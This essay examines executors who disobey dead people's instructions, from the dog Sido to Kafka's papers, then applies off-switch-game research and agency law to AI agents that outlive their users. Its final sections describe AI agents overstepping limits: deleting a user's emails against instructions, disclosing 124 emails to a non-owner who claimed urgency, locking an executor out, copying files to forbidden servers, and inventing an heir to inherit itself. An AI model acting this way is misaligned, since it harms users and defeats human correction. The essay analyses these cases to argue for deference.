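Mary Murphy of San Francisco died in 1979, leaving a dog called Sido. According to Jamieson's *The Family Pet*, her will directed that any dog she owned be taken to a particular vet as promptly as possible and "immediately put to death". The San Francisco SPCA, an animal welfare charity, learned of the clause, and its president, Richard Avanzino, took Sido into his home and refused to give her up.

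Murphy's executor, Rebecca Wells Smith, sued for the dog so that she could carry out the will. The dog legally belonged to the estate, and the will left Smith no choice about what to do with the dog. Avanzino told CBS News, in *1980 Flashback* (2015), that Smith "was only doing what Mary Murphy asked for". Avanzino himself acted on his own judgment, and according to the San Francisco SPCA's *Legacy Society News* (2026), he faced possible jail in the spring of 1980 for refusing to comply with a court order.

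Avanzino also lobbied the California legislature, which unanimously passed a bill to save Sido, and the governor signed it on June 16, 1980. The next day, Judge Jay Pfotenhauer ruled that the clause was invalid, according to the San Francisco SPCA's *Our Animals* (2025). Avanzino adopted Sido, who lived until November 1985.

According to Jamieson, the judge considered evidence of Murphy's concern for Sido and concluded that she would have wanted the dog to live if someone could find her a good home. He also took account of more than 3,000 letters in support of saving Sido, and found that the public disapproved of such an order.

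Sparing Sido went against the wording of the instruction. Whether it served the purpose depends on why Murphy wanted Sido killed. If she feared that nobody would look after Sido, or that a shelter would sell her for experiments, a good home removed the reason for killing her. If she thought Sido would be miserable with anyone else, six months in Avanzino's home was evidence that she was wrong. But if she did not want Sido to have another owner, even one who made her happy, adoption defeated her purpose. Jamieson points out that a court could not interpret a will as allowing adoption if its author clearly intended the animal not to go to a new home.

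The word "immediately" gives some support to this last reading, since it left Smith no time to look for a home. But Murphy may have wanted to spare Sido weeks in a kennel. The judge's reading seems the most likely, because Murphy apparently loved the dog and nothing suggests she was possessive. It is not certain, partly because much of what is known about her motives comes from Avanzino, who badly wanted to save Sido.

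If Murphy had added "even if someone offers her a good home", only public policy or the new statute could have saved Sido, and the judge would have been overruling Murphy. A Seattle judge faced a similar case in 1955. According to Trial Ad Notes' *Judge Spares Dog from Euthanasia* (2007), the owner believed she had spoiled her dog so badly it could not be happy with anyone else. Her executor asked for an order to kill it, and Judge Hugh Todd refused on humanitarian grounds, saying a dog has some rights too.

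Evidence about the owner is a more stable basis for a decision than public feeling. CBS News reports that people killed 16 million dogs and cats in the United States in 1980, and very few of those animals prompted thousands of letters. Most clauses that require a pet to be put down do not reach a judge. Jamieson cites a survey of 25 American vets, five of whom had put down pets because a will required it.

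This reasoning makes a weaker case for saving manuscripts. Unlike a novel, a dog can suffer or be happy whatever its owner wants. Murphy feared what would happen to Sido, so finding the dog a good home could address her concern. Kafka thought his novels had failed, and a publisher or library could not change that by taking good care of them.

### Why the law prefers a court

An executor usually knows the dead person's family and papers better than a judge. But the executor may also be an heir, a rival or a former lover, and can decide without telling anyone. A court notifies the people affected, hears evidence under oath and gives reasons that a higher court can review. Its order also protects the executor from later complaints if the executor follows it.

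The delay involved in going to court can improve the decision. In the Capers case, the judge decided early on that the dogs should live at least until the audit of the estate, as Time reported in *It's a Dog's Life*. By the hearing in September 1964, they were living with a couple in the country, and Capers's own vet testified that they were even happier there than they had been with her. The judge concluded that Capers had wrongly feared that they would grieve or lack care. If the executors had obeyed her promptly, nobody would have had this evidence. An executor who is unsure about an order to burn papers should likewise keep them closed and ask the court quickly, since waiting for years without asking amounts to refusing.

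Judges can be too rigid about written wills. Baron, in *Fixed Intentions*, says that courts rarely let a person's later informal statements override a will, even though people often write on their wills or send letters that contradict them. If an author tells everyone at dinner that she has changed her mind about having her work burned, her executor may have good evidence that a judge will not act on. The executor should still present it, because it may help clarify an ambiguous clause or persuade the heirs to agree.

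### When nobody complains

A court can overrule an executor only if somebody sues, and nobody seemed likely to sue over Albee's plays. The person suing needs standing, a legal interest that entitles them to bring the case. People who inherit and unpaid creditors normally have standing, but a friend who knows that the author wanted a diary burned normally does not.

Heirs have a financial reason to stop an executor from burning a valuable manuscript but little reason to sue one who keeps it, which favours disobedience when the instruction is to destroy papers. Judges therefore mostly hear about orders to destroy things when somebody wants to save them. The dogs had influential defenders too, since Pennsylvania's attorney general intervened for Capers's setters. Sido's case reached a judge because Smith, the executor, wanted to obey Murphy's instruction and Avanzino had the dog. If Smith had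 let him keep Sido, it is hard to see who would have sued on Murphy's behalf.

When an executor asks a court about a diary, there may be nobody to defend the author's wish. The judge could appoint a lawyer to argue for obeying it, and could read the disputed pages in private so that the hearing does not expose them.

An author can also give someone a reason to object. She could leave her nephew $50,000 on condition that he burns her diaries within a year, with the money going to a hospital if he doesn't. The hospital would then have a financial interest in whether he obeyed. Jones's will contained no such alternative gift, which made it easier for the court to treat her condition as no condition at all. Simmons suggests putting creative works in a trust whose trustee shares the author's values, and discusses naming an enforcer because such a trust has no beneficiary to enforce it. Somebody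 would then argue for the destruction, though a court could still refuse to enforce it on grounds of public policy.

### Removal and personal liability

A court can remove an executor who disobeys its orders, mismanages the estate or fails to perform a duty. It can also demand accounts, reduce the executor's fees and order the executor to repay losses personally. Someone who defies a direct court order, as Avanzino did, also risks jail for contempt. In a dispute described by the New Jersey Courts, a man named Chinh asked for the executor, Thu, to be removed and accused her of fraud and breach of fiduciary duty. The first judge thought the will's wording about carrying out instructions imposed only a moral obligation. He did not grant Chinh judgment on those claims, but he still ordered Thu to provide accounts.

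An executor's personal liability depends mostly on financial loss. Suppose an author's will tells the executor to burn a manuscript that a library would buy for $200,000. If he burns it and a court later decides that the instruction was invalid, he may have to pay the heirs $200,000 of his own money. If he instead sells it to the library and gives the heirs the proceeds, they have lost nothing and probably cannot recover anything from him, even if the instruction was valid. An executor who thinks only about his own liability will therefore not burn the manuscript, however clearly the author told him to.

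## How far an agent should trust its own judgment

Executors who keep papers that the author wanted burned often say the author did not really mean it. Brod argued this about Kafka, and the judge who spared the dog Sido reasoned similarly about Mary Murphy. An executor who says this is predicting what the author would say if asked, and should have some idea of how often people get such predictions wrong before acting on one.

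Nobody can check a prediction of what someone who has died would have wanted, but medical researchers have tested how well people predict the wishes of a relative who may one day be unable to speak.

### How well relatives predict

When a patient is in a coma or has severe dementia, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient named or a close relative. The surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed sixteen studies of how often surrogates get this right. Researchers described an imaginary illness to people who could still answer for themselves, asked which treatments they would want, and then separately asked each person's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient was in a coma after a major stroke, with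 little chance of waking, and the question was whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped.

The studies covered 151 scenarios and collected 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

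A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71 percent for surrogates' predictions, with a range of 33 to 100 percent. Its evidence on whether conversation helps is less discouraging. In one study it lists, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher made better predictions than those who had not.

An accuracy of 68 percent is impressive only if a stranger would do worse. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that ignored everything personal about the patient. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare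 the two, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent, so knowing the patient personally gave the surrogates no advantage. Similarly, an executor who knew the dead person better than anyone may predict their wishes no better than someone who assumes that people who ask for their papers to be burned generally mean it.

People also overestimate how well they know each other. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people aged fifty and over in Switzerland, more than 80 percent of whom thought they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well. Participants rated how important eleven things, such as not dying alone, were to their partner on a four-point scale. On average, their answers matched their partner's on only five of the eleven, and on between eight and nine when they only had to say whether each thing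 was important or not. The confident participants were somewhat more accurate. But earlier research suggests that surrogates often assume patients want what the surrogates themselves would want. An executor who loves literature could easily make the same mistake about an author who asked for a novel to be burned.

Predicting an unusual wish is especially hard. In a separate study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a drug that dissolves blood clots. The pairs agreed 96 percent of the time, mainly because almost everyone wanted the drug. Five patients wanted to refuse it, and surrogates predicted five refusals, but only one of those predictions was correct. An executor who believes that an author did not mean a plain instruction is also predicting an unusual wish, so a good record of predicting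 the author's ordinary preferences is weak evidence that the executor is right.

### How much freedom people want to give

A patient can mean an instruction and still let someone else depart from it. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 patients whether they would want to stay on dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They also asked how much leeway a surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so was in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine percent would allow none, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot and 31 percent complete leeway.

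A later paper, *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, found a similar willingness to give surrogates leeway over taking part in medical studies. A month after discussing the subject at length, 71 percent of people were willing to allow it for a risky gene-transfer experiment.

An executor might therefore be right that an author would forgive disobedience, even if the author meant the instruction. But the dialysis patients disagreed so much about this that an executor cannot assume it of any particular author. He needs evidence, such as the letter in which Hume let Adam Smith decide whether to publish the *Dialogues*. An author can make clear which he wants by adding "unless you think this would be a mistake" or "even if you think this is a mistake" to the instruction.

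### Incapacity and death

A patient who cannot speak may still feel pain or enjoy a meal. *Dying well with reduced agency*, a review of decisions about people with dementia, brain injury or frailty, reports that families gave more weight to how their relative seemed to be doing than to what the relative had once said. A daughter who sees her mother laughing every afternoon has a reason to treat her pneumonia, whatever her mother said about dementia ten years earlier. An executor has no such evidence of how an author is doing, because the author is dead. Dialysis patients also granted leeway to protect their own interests as patients, so their choice is poor evidence that authors would let an executor save a book for its readers.

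Surrogates usually have to infer what a patient wanted, because most patients have left no instructions. An executor with a note that reads "burn everything" has direct evidence of the author's wishes, and to disobey it he must explain why it is misleading. He starts from a better position than a surrogate, but only if he gives the note proper weight. The 68 percent figure therefore doesn't apply directly to executors, though it is a reason not to expect too much insight from love and long acquaintance.

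The note may be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of end-of-life preferences which found that most patients' wishes were stable but about 30 percent changed unexpectedly. The author may have changed their mind too, but unless later letters or conversations show this, the executor knows only that a change was possible, which is true of nearly every instruction.

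Any records that contain such evidence are worth reading directly. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) makes this point against AI systems that would predict patients' wishes from their digital records.

### What asking is worth

When a principal dies, the most useful thing the agent loses is the chance to ask them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to calculate the value of that chance. It models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

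The same choice arises without robots. Suppose Clara has written a travel journal, and her friend Tom is thinking of sending it to a publisher. He thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she would be glad, which he values at +10 for her, and a 40 percent chance that she would be mortified, which he values at −20. While she is alive, he has these options:

1. **Send it without asking.** This is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
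2. **Leave it in the drawer.** This is worth 0.
3. **Ask her first.** If she would be glad, she says yes and gains 10. If she would be mortified, she says no and loses nothing. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking is worth 6 more than the best he can do alone. In general, if *U* is the value of the action to the person, the gain from asking is the average of max(*U*, 0) minus the larger of 0 and the average of *U*. The gain is never negative if the person always answers in her own interest and asking has no drawbacks of its own, because her veto removes only the bad outcomes. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might help her and might harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational person's decision worse on average.

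Once Clara has died, Tom can only send the journal or leave it, so the best he can do falls from 6 to 0. If he announced his plan and waited for an objection, he would send the journal every time, because Clara will never object, and the plan would again be worth −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note more generally that deferring has no advantage if the person's response is unrelated to whether the action is good for her.

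Tom can still ask somebody else. Suppose Clara's sister would predict Clara's answer correctly 68 percent of the time, whichever answer it was. Following her advice would be worth 0.6 × 0.68 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.32 × 20, or about 1.5. That is better than leaving the journal in the drawer, but only about a quarter of what Clara's own answer would have been worth. An agent should therefore ask difficult questions early. If Tom had asked Clara about the journal a month before she died, he would have had the full benefit of her answer.

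### When the principal's own answer is unreliable

The case for asking weakens if the principal may give the wrong answer. If Clara answered wrongly with probability *e*, asking would be worth 6 − 14*e*. That is still better than leaving the journal alone as long as she was wrong less than about 43 percent of the time. An agent can therefore have good reason to defer to a principal whose judgment is imperfect.

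Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which deferring is a mistake. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car is much better than the child at judging what it should do. Brod treated Kafka a little like the toddler when he dismissed the notes as products of despair. But an author is far better able to decide what happens to his own novels than a toddler is to decide when a car should stop. Brod had to be confident both that he knew Kafka's real wishes and that Kafka could not judge them himself.

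An agent is hard to correct if it is too certain of what a person wants and believes the person to be irrational. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot like this has less reason to let itself be switched off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which considers people who reason imperfectly, deferring again depends on the agent's uncertainty. An executor has to question his own judgment because a dead principal can't argue with him.

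*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning what the person wants, or it might not be certain that asking would reveal it. Executors can have the same problems. An executor who has already decided to publish does not value evidence against publishing. And scholars still dispute what answer Kafka gave Brod in their half-joking exchange in 1921.

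The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, with these values:

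| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking, since a mistake there does little harm, and checks only before running the new code, which could crash the computer.

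An executor can divide a dead person's papers in a similar way. He can recycle the newspapers on his own judgment, because little depends on them, and save his doubts for the manuscripts. He may also know something the author didn't, for example that a library has offered to take the notebooks. But the author knew why she wanted them burned, and he may not know. Garber and colleagues prove that extra communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, and that if one can pass on everything they have observed, the other can make the decision alone. This gives authors another reason to explain their instructions.

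### Obedience when the agent has the wrong picture

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a formal case for sometimes disobeying. In its model, a person who knows what she values but sometimes orders the wrong thing gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot tries to infer her values from them. The paper proves that if the robot's assumptions about her are correct, acting on the inferred values never does worse on average than obeying, and does better unless she is perfectly rational.

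This result may not support an executor who overrides a foolish instruction. The robot learns from a series of orders, and in the simulations its advantage over an obedient robot grew as it saw more of them. An executor may have only one order to destroy papers and will never receive another.

The result also depends on whether the robot's model includes the kinds of things the person might care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of these out, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less damage. The robot became more obedient but still outperformed one that always obeyed.

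An executor who assumes that authors care only about fame, money and readers will think an order to burn a promising diary is irrational, because he has left out shame, privacy and loyalty to the people in it. The Missouri judges who attributed Louise Johnston's demolition order to caprice may have reasoned this way. An executor can reduce the risk of misjudging an instruction this way by listing more possible motives than he thinks he needs and asking whether the instruction makes sense under any of them.

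Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that it is missing something. For a while it obeys every order and records how often its own reasoning, based on only one order, would have led it to do the same. If its reasoning often disagrees with the orders, it probably misunderstands the person and should go on obeying. An executor can apply a similar test to the author's past decisions. If he also thought it senseless when she refused a prize, turned down interviews and withdrew a finished book, it is more likely that he misunderstands her than that all of her decisions were wrong.

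### A worked example

Suppose that 10 percent of instructions to destroy papers are not really meant, and that executors can tell whether an instruction was meant with 68 percent accuracy, whether it was or not. The 10 percent is invented, because nobody knows the true figure, and the 68 percent comes from medicine. Among 1,000 such instructions, 100 are not meant and 900 are.

The executors correctly identify 68 of the 100 instructions that are not meant, but they also misjudge 288 (32 percent) of the other 900 as not meant. They therefore conclude "not meant" 356 times and are right in 68 of those cases, or 19 percent. An executor who has sincerely concluded that the author did not mean an instruction should still think there is an 81 percent chance that she did.

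The result is low because most of the instructions were meant, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms. If half of all instructions were not meant, a verdict of "not meant" would be right 68 percent of the time. With the original 10 percent, executors would have to be more than 90 percent accurate for that verdict to be more likely right than wrong.

Real executors probably do not make both kinds of mistake equally often. One who badly wants to save the papers might recognise 90 of the 100 instructions that were not meant, but also reject half of the 900 that were. He would then reject 540 instructions and be right about 90 of them, or 17 percent. His eagerness would help him find more of the exceptions but make each rejection slightly less reliable.

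Even if an executor's conclusion that the author did not mean her instruction has only a 0.19 probability of being right, that does not settle what he should do, because one mistake may be much worse than the other. If keeping papers she wanted destroyed counts as a loss of 1, and destroying papers she wanted kept is equally bad, his expected loss is 0.19 from burning them and 0.81 from keeping them, so he should burn them. If wrongful destruction is nine times as bad, the expected loss from burning rises to about 1.7, and he should keep them. Keeping them becomes the better choice once wrongful destruction is a little over four times as bad as wrongful keeping.

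The table gives the total losses from 1,000 instructions under different policies.

| Policy | Both mistakes equally bad | Wrongful destruction 9 times worse | Wrongful destruction 25 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always burn | 100 | 900 | 2,500 |
| Burn unless the verdict is "not meant" | 320 | 576 | 1,088 |
| Always keep | 900 | 900 | 900 |

With these numbers, the executor should act on his own judgment only if wrongly destroying papers is between about 4 and 19 times worse than wrongly keeping them, as in the middle column. If the two mistakes are equally bad, he does best by always obeying, whatever his doubts. If wrongful destruction is 25 times worse, he does best by keeping everything, even the papers of authors he is sure meant what they wrote.

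### Whose losses count

An executor could reach either answer by choosing the weights, so he needs a reason for them. If he counts only what matters to the author, the weights depend on what the papers are. She would lose a great deal if he burned a novel she had regained her faith in. But if she never wanted anyone to read her diary, she might consider a stranger reading it at least as bad as losing a diary she would have kept, so equal weights would be reasonable.

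If the executor burns the novel, readers lose it whether or not the author meant the instruction. Suppose again that the two mistakes are equally bad for her, and that burning the novel would also harm readers by some amount *r*. After a verdict of "not meant", the expected harm is 0.19 + *r* from burning it and 0.81 from keeping it. Keeping it is therefore better if *r* is more than about 0.62, provided that someone eventually lets people read it. But the executor would then be saving the novel mainly for its readers while believing that its author probably wanted it destroyed. That is beneficial disobedience, and he should not describe it as an interpretation of her wishes.

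Losses to other people can change what the executor should do. Suppose wrongly burning a diary is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it. If the executor counts only the author's losses, the expected loss is 0.81 from keeping the diary and 1.72 from burning it, so the executor should keep it. But suppose keeping it would lead to its publication, and her former husband would suffer a loss of 1 because it describes his breakdown. He would suffer that loss whatever she intended, so the expected loss from keeping the diary rises to 0.81 + 1 = 1.81, and the executor should burn it.

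A promise to obey is harder to include in these calculations, because an executor's reason to keep it does not depend on how much anyone would lose.

The arithmetic doesn't determine the weights, but it makes them explicit. An executor who writes down "nine times worse" before he opens the box commits himself to a figure that an heir or a judge can question. If he chooses the figure after finding a novel he loves, he may only be working backwards from the answer he wants. He could also ask someone with the opposite interest to propose a figure, such as a friend who knows that the diary mentions her.

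### Sealing

Instead of burning or publishing the papers, the executor can seal them, keeping them intact but closed to readers for a fixed time or until a court decides. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) describes how an AI agent might handle an instruction that conflicts with its wider goals. It can propose an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the instruction. Her model is a guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic. The dog's refusal lasts a few seconds, and the owner can repeat the command once the car has passed. An executor cannot ask the dead principal for clarification, but he can at least make his refusal temporary by sealing the papers.

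*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, allows a similar compromise. When carrying out an instruction would be irreversible and the stakes are high, an agent may ask for confirmation, decline, or do the safe parts of the task and refuse the dangerous one. An agent told to burn papers could collect them and make sure nobody reads them, but refuse to burn them.

The main argument for sealing the papers is that burning them is irreversible. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning AI models with a written specification, reproduces one under which a model should accept a worse expected outcome if this reduces the risk of irreversible harm, since "missed opportunities can usually be revisited". That specification is meant for catastrophes much larger than the loss of a manuscript, but the same reasoning applies. An executor who seals the papers can still burn them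 next year, whereas Byron's friends could not reconsider after burning his memoirs.

If the author merely thought a novel was bad, burning it is the only irreversible mistake the executor is likely to make. But nobody can undo reading a diary either, so irreversibility alone does not favour sealing one.

Sealing papers still breaches an order to destroy them. Kafka asked Brod to burn his papers as soon as possible, so locking them in a safe would have disobeyed him. O'Neill's embargo was different because he wanted the manuscript kept but closed. Sealing gives an author some privacy for as long as the seal holds, but it doesn't help if she wanted a failed novel to stop existing.

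Whether the breach is worthwhile depends on what the executor could learn during the delay. For the executor who has concluded "not meant" and thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, burning the papers at once has an expected loss of 0.19. Suppose he instead seals them for a year, searches the author's letters and questions her friends, and has a 50 percent chance of learning for certain what she wanted. If he finds nothing, he burns them. This cuts the expected loss from wrongful destruction to about 0.10. A 5 percent chance that someone gets at the papers during the year, with a loss of 1 if she wanted them destroyed, would add 0.04. The total is about 0.14, so sealing the papers is better than burning them at once, even though he should burn them if he has to make a final choice today.

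If the author lived alone and left few letters, the search might have only a 10 percent chance of success. The expected loss from wrongful destruction then falls only to 0.17, and the risk of exposure brings the total to 0.21, so burning the papers at once is slightly better. These figures leave out any loss from the delay itself, which would count further against sealing.

Keeping papers sealed becomes harder to justify with time. Most of the useful evidence turns up early, while the author's friends are alive and her letters are still in one place, but the risk of exposure keeps accumulating. If a sealed box has a 1 percent chance of being opened improperly each year, the chance over fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. The people responsible for the box also change. Schocken's heirs did not consider themselves bound by his agreement about Kafka's letters to Felice, and a grandson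 who inherits a locked trunk may not know why it is locked. A biographer who hears of the papers can press the family to open them.

Sealing an author's papers for a long time can still make sense if there is evidence that her objection would have ended by the time they are opened, for instance because she only wanted to spare her children. An executor who seals them merely in the hope that people will care less about her wishes in eighty years is leaving someone else to disobey her.

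An executor who seals papers because he is unsure should therefore decide at the start how the question will be settled. He can tell the heirs what the instruction was, leave the box unread with someone who has no stake in its contents, and set a date for asking a court. He should also say what will happen if nothing new turns up by then, as Hume did when he set a deadline for the *Dialogues*. If the author wanted her papers destroyed, he can write on the box that it is to be burned unopened on a certain date unless a court has ordered otherwise, and name someone to burn it if he has died.

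## AI agents that outlive their users

An AI agent may never learn that its user has died. If a woman has told her agent to pay her bills, answer invitations and post a photograph every Friday, it will keep doing all this after she dies, because nothing in its instructions depends on her being alive. Her friends might get a cheerful reply from her account on the day of her funeral. If she also told it to delete old files each month, it will keep doing so even though she can no longer tell it which ones to keep.

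Desai and Riedl mention a security researcher at Meta whose agent, OpenClaw, ignored her instructions and deleted her emails. Unlike a user who has died, she was there to deal with the problem.

After a user dies, an agent that runs on a company's servers will usually stop when her bank cancels her card or the company closes her account. By then it may have spent her money or deleted something valuable. It may also stop halfway through a task she cared about, for instance after deleting her diary from her laptop but before deleting the backup.

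### Two designs for agents without a living user

Two recent papers describe hypothetical agents that would keep running after their users die. Both are works of speculative design, the practice of inventing a plausible technology to study its consequences. The agents would run on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain so that no single owner can alter it or switch it off. They would buy computing power with their own money. Some agents already work like this on Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024.

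Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, describe an agent that starts work when its user dies. It would go through these stages:

1. **Drafting.** An AI interviewer asks the user what the agent may say, spend and refuse to do after the user's death, and what may bring it to an end. The user can revise the answers for as long as they live, and can rehearse them by talking to a simulation of the agent.
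2. **Proof of death.** Anyone may report the death but must put down a deposit. Evidence can come from official registries, from witnesses the user chose, or from the user's long silence. Other people then have time to object, and they get longer if the evidence is weak. Any authenticated sign of life from the user cancels the claim, and the person who made it loses the deposit.
3. **Action.** The user's instructions become permanent and the agent receives the money set aside for it. It may switch to newer AI models, but the instructions still bind it. People can end it only by a method the user agreed to in advance, such as a joint decision by descendants or a statement from a court.

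Members of the public have used a website to draft instructions for an agent to follow after their death, though nobody can activate them. One participant, who did not want to look worse dead than alive, asked the agent to keep their photographs online forever and touch up the bad ones.

Hu and Long warn that this design removes a protection. People who rely on human executors have to trust them, and Hu and Long write that "Trust was the safety valve". Brod could adapt Kafka's instructions to circumstances, whereas a faithful agent would have burned the manuscripts. Nobody could change permanent instructions if they began to harm the living.

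Max Brod's refusal to burn Kafka's manuscripts makes disobedience look good, but the same freedom allowed Byron's executor to burn his memoirs. Ida Capers's will is a better example. It ordered her dogs put down, but her executors asked a court first, and the delay showed that the dogs were happy with new owners. An AI agent with permanent instructions and enough money to pay a vet would have had them killed within days.

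The user can keep some protection against harmful instructions by letting a court end the agent. But that choice belongs to the person whose instructions may need correcting, and a determined user could instead give the power to a group of descendants who will never agree. Ending the agent is also a crude remedy. A judge can change one term of a trust and leave the rest alone, but here the living would have to accept the harmful instruction or lose everything else the agent does.

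*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) starts from the worry that an agent might carry on with nobody responsible for it. It imagines a family with a death certificate and a court order but nobody to serve them on: "My father is dead and his agent has not noticed." Its answer is a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a community-governed commons.

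Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own rule. A thief could forge proof that a living owner had died. Someone who had a dead owner's passwords could suppress the proof and keep the profits. Because a valuable agent changes hands automatically when its owner dies, the rule could also give someone a reason to kill the owner. Adding more checks makes forgery harder but raises the value of a fake human identity. In the last scenario, an agent invents a human heir and in effect inherits itself. They also admit that nobody could force agents on such a network to adopt the standard.

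A human heir would restore much of what Hu and Long fear losing, because a court could question the heir and give them orders. But the standard does not settle whose wishes the agent should then follow. Suppose a novelist's agent has orders to delete her last book, and her son inherits the agent. As its new owner, he could presumably cancel the order and sell the book. Like some other heirs, he would have a financial reason to disobey her, but he would also control the one assistant she had trusted to carry out her wishes.

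### What agency law asks of an AI agent

The main proposals for how AI agents should treat instructions were written for living users, so they need adapting when the user dies. The law on human agents is one starting point. It requires an agent to follow lawful instructions, interpret the principal's wishes reasonably, and sometimes ask for clarification, as Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents*. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often.

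In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai describe how an agent fills gaps in an instruction. If someone tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, the agent has implied authority to choose the courier. An agent told to delete a novel can likewise choose which copy to delete first, but it probably lacks implied authority to read the novel and decide whether the author was right to want it deleted.

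Developers commonly train AI models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl also want models to be loyal to the user and open with other people about acting for that user. They point to a February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, which ranked the instructions of the company running the service above the user's, though the user might never see the company's instructions. A user who might eventually have noticed that her agent favours the company can no longer do so once she dies, and a company that earns a monthly fee has a reason to keep her account open.

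Desai and Riedl also distinguish between asking what an instruction means when the user gives it and asking for confirmation before carrying it out. OpenAI said its Operator agent would always ask before doing anything significant or irreversible, although a Washington Post reporter found that it had bought him a dozen eggs for $31 without asking. Requiring confirmation is a good way to keep an agent from deleting a novel by mistake, but an author who has died can't confirm. If the agent waits only for her answer, it will never carry out her instruction and so will disobey her by default, but if it treats her silence as consent, it could still delete the novel by mistake. The agent needs to know in advance who can answer in her place.

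Kolt notes that in an emergency, agency law lets an agent who cannot reach the principal appoint someone else to help if that is necessary to protect the principal's interests. By analogy, an AI agent whose user has died could bring in her executor without being told to.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that AI agents can meet the duties of human agents. An AI agent has no money or reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. It also cannot reliably tell its user from a stranger. In one test they cite, agents disclosed 124 emails after a non-owner called the request urgent. A relative could use the same trick to make an agent delete a diary or keep it.

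### Loyalty within the law, and beyond it

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents should be loyal to their users only within the law, at least where the stakes are high. Its main concern is a government staffed by AI agents that would carry out any order, but the principle also applies to a dead person's files. The paper quotes a legal encyclopedia's statement that an agent need not follow instructions "that exceed the legal limits on the principal's right to direct action". If an author has told her agent to delete her unpublished novel after she dies, that order alone may not entitle the agent to do so, because the novel becomes part of her estate at her death and others may then own it.

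*Law-Following AI* gives the agent a reason to check with the executor, but it doesn't help with an order that is lawful but looks like a terrible mistake. It would allow the agent to delete a masterpiece if the will validly required it and no court objected.

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* recommends that future AI able to match people at most tasks should aim to do what its user means and check before doing anything important. It should learn what people mean by their words, without trying to work out what they want deep down. The essay compares it to a good employee who is sure the boss needs a holiday but would not clear the boss's calendar without asking. On this view, Brod should have asked Kafka in person what he meant and accepted the answer.

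The essay also recommends that the AI remain open to later instructions and not obsessively pursue its reading of the last one. A user's death makes this difficult because she can no longer give instructions. An agent could keep to the spirit of the advice by taking further instructions from the executor or a court on matters the law lets them decide. It would be a worse reading to conclude that the agent should carry out her last order as quickly as possible because nobody can change it any more.

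Mirsky allows agents more independence and describes how disobedience could grow with an agent's freedom. At level 0, an agent has no freedom and can only appear to disobey, for instance because a motor has failed. The last column of the table gives an example of each higher level for an agent told to delete a novel.

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers help nobody asked for, but leaves the decision to people | Tells the executor that a publisher has asked about the novel |
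| 2 | Ignores a particular instruction | Declines to delete the novel and says so |
| 3 | Takes control from a person for a time | Locks the executor out of the folder |
| 4 | Breaks the limits set for it | Copies the novel to a server it may not use |
| 5 | Rejects its whole mission | Gives up acting for the author and publishes the novel |

An agent acting for someone who has died should go no further than level 2. If it declines to delete the novel, the executor can still delete it another way, so people can correct the agent. At level 3 and above, the agent begins to prevent people from correcting it.

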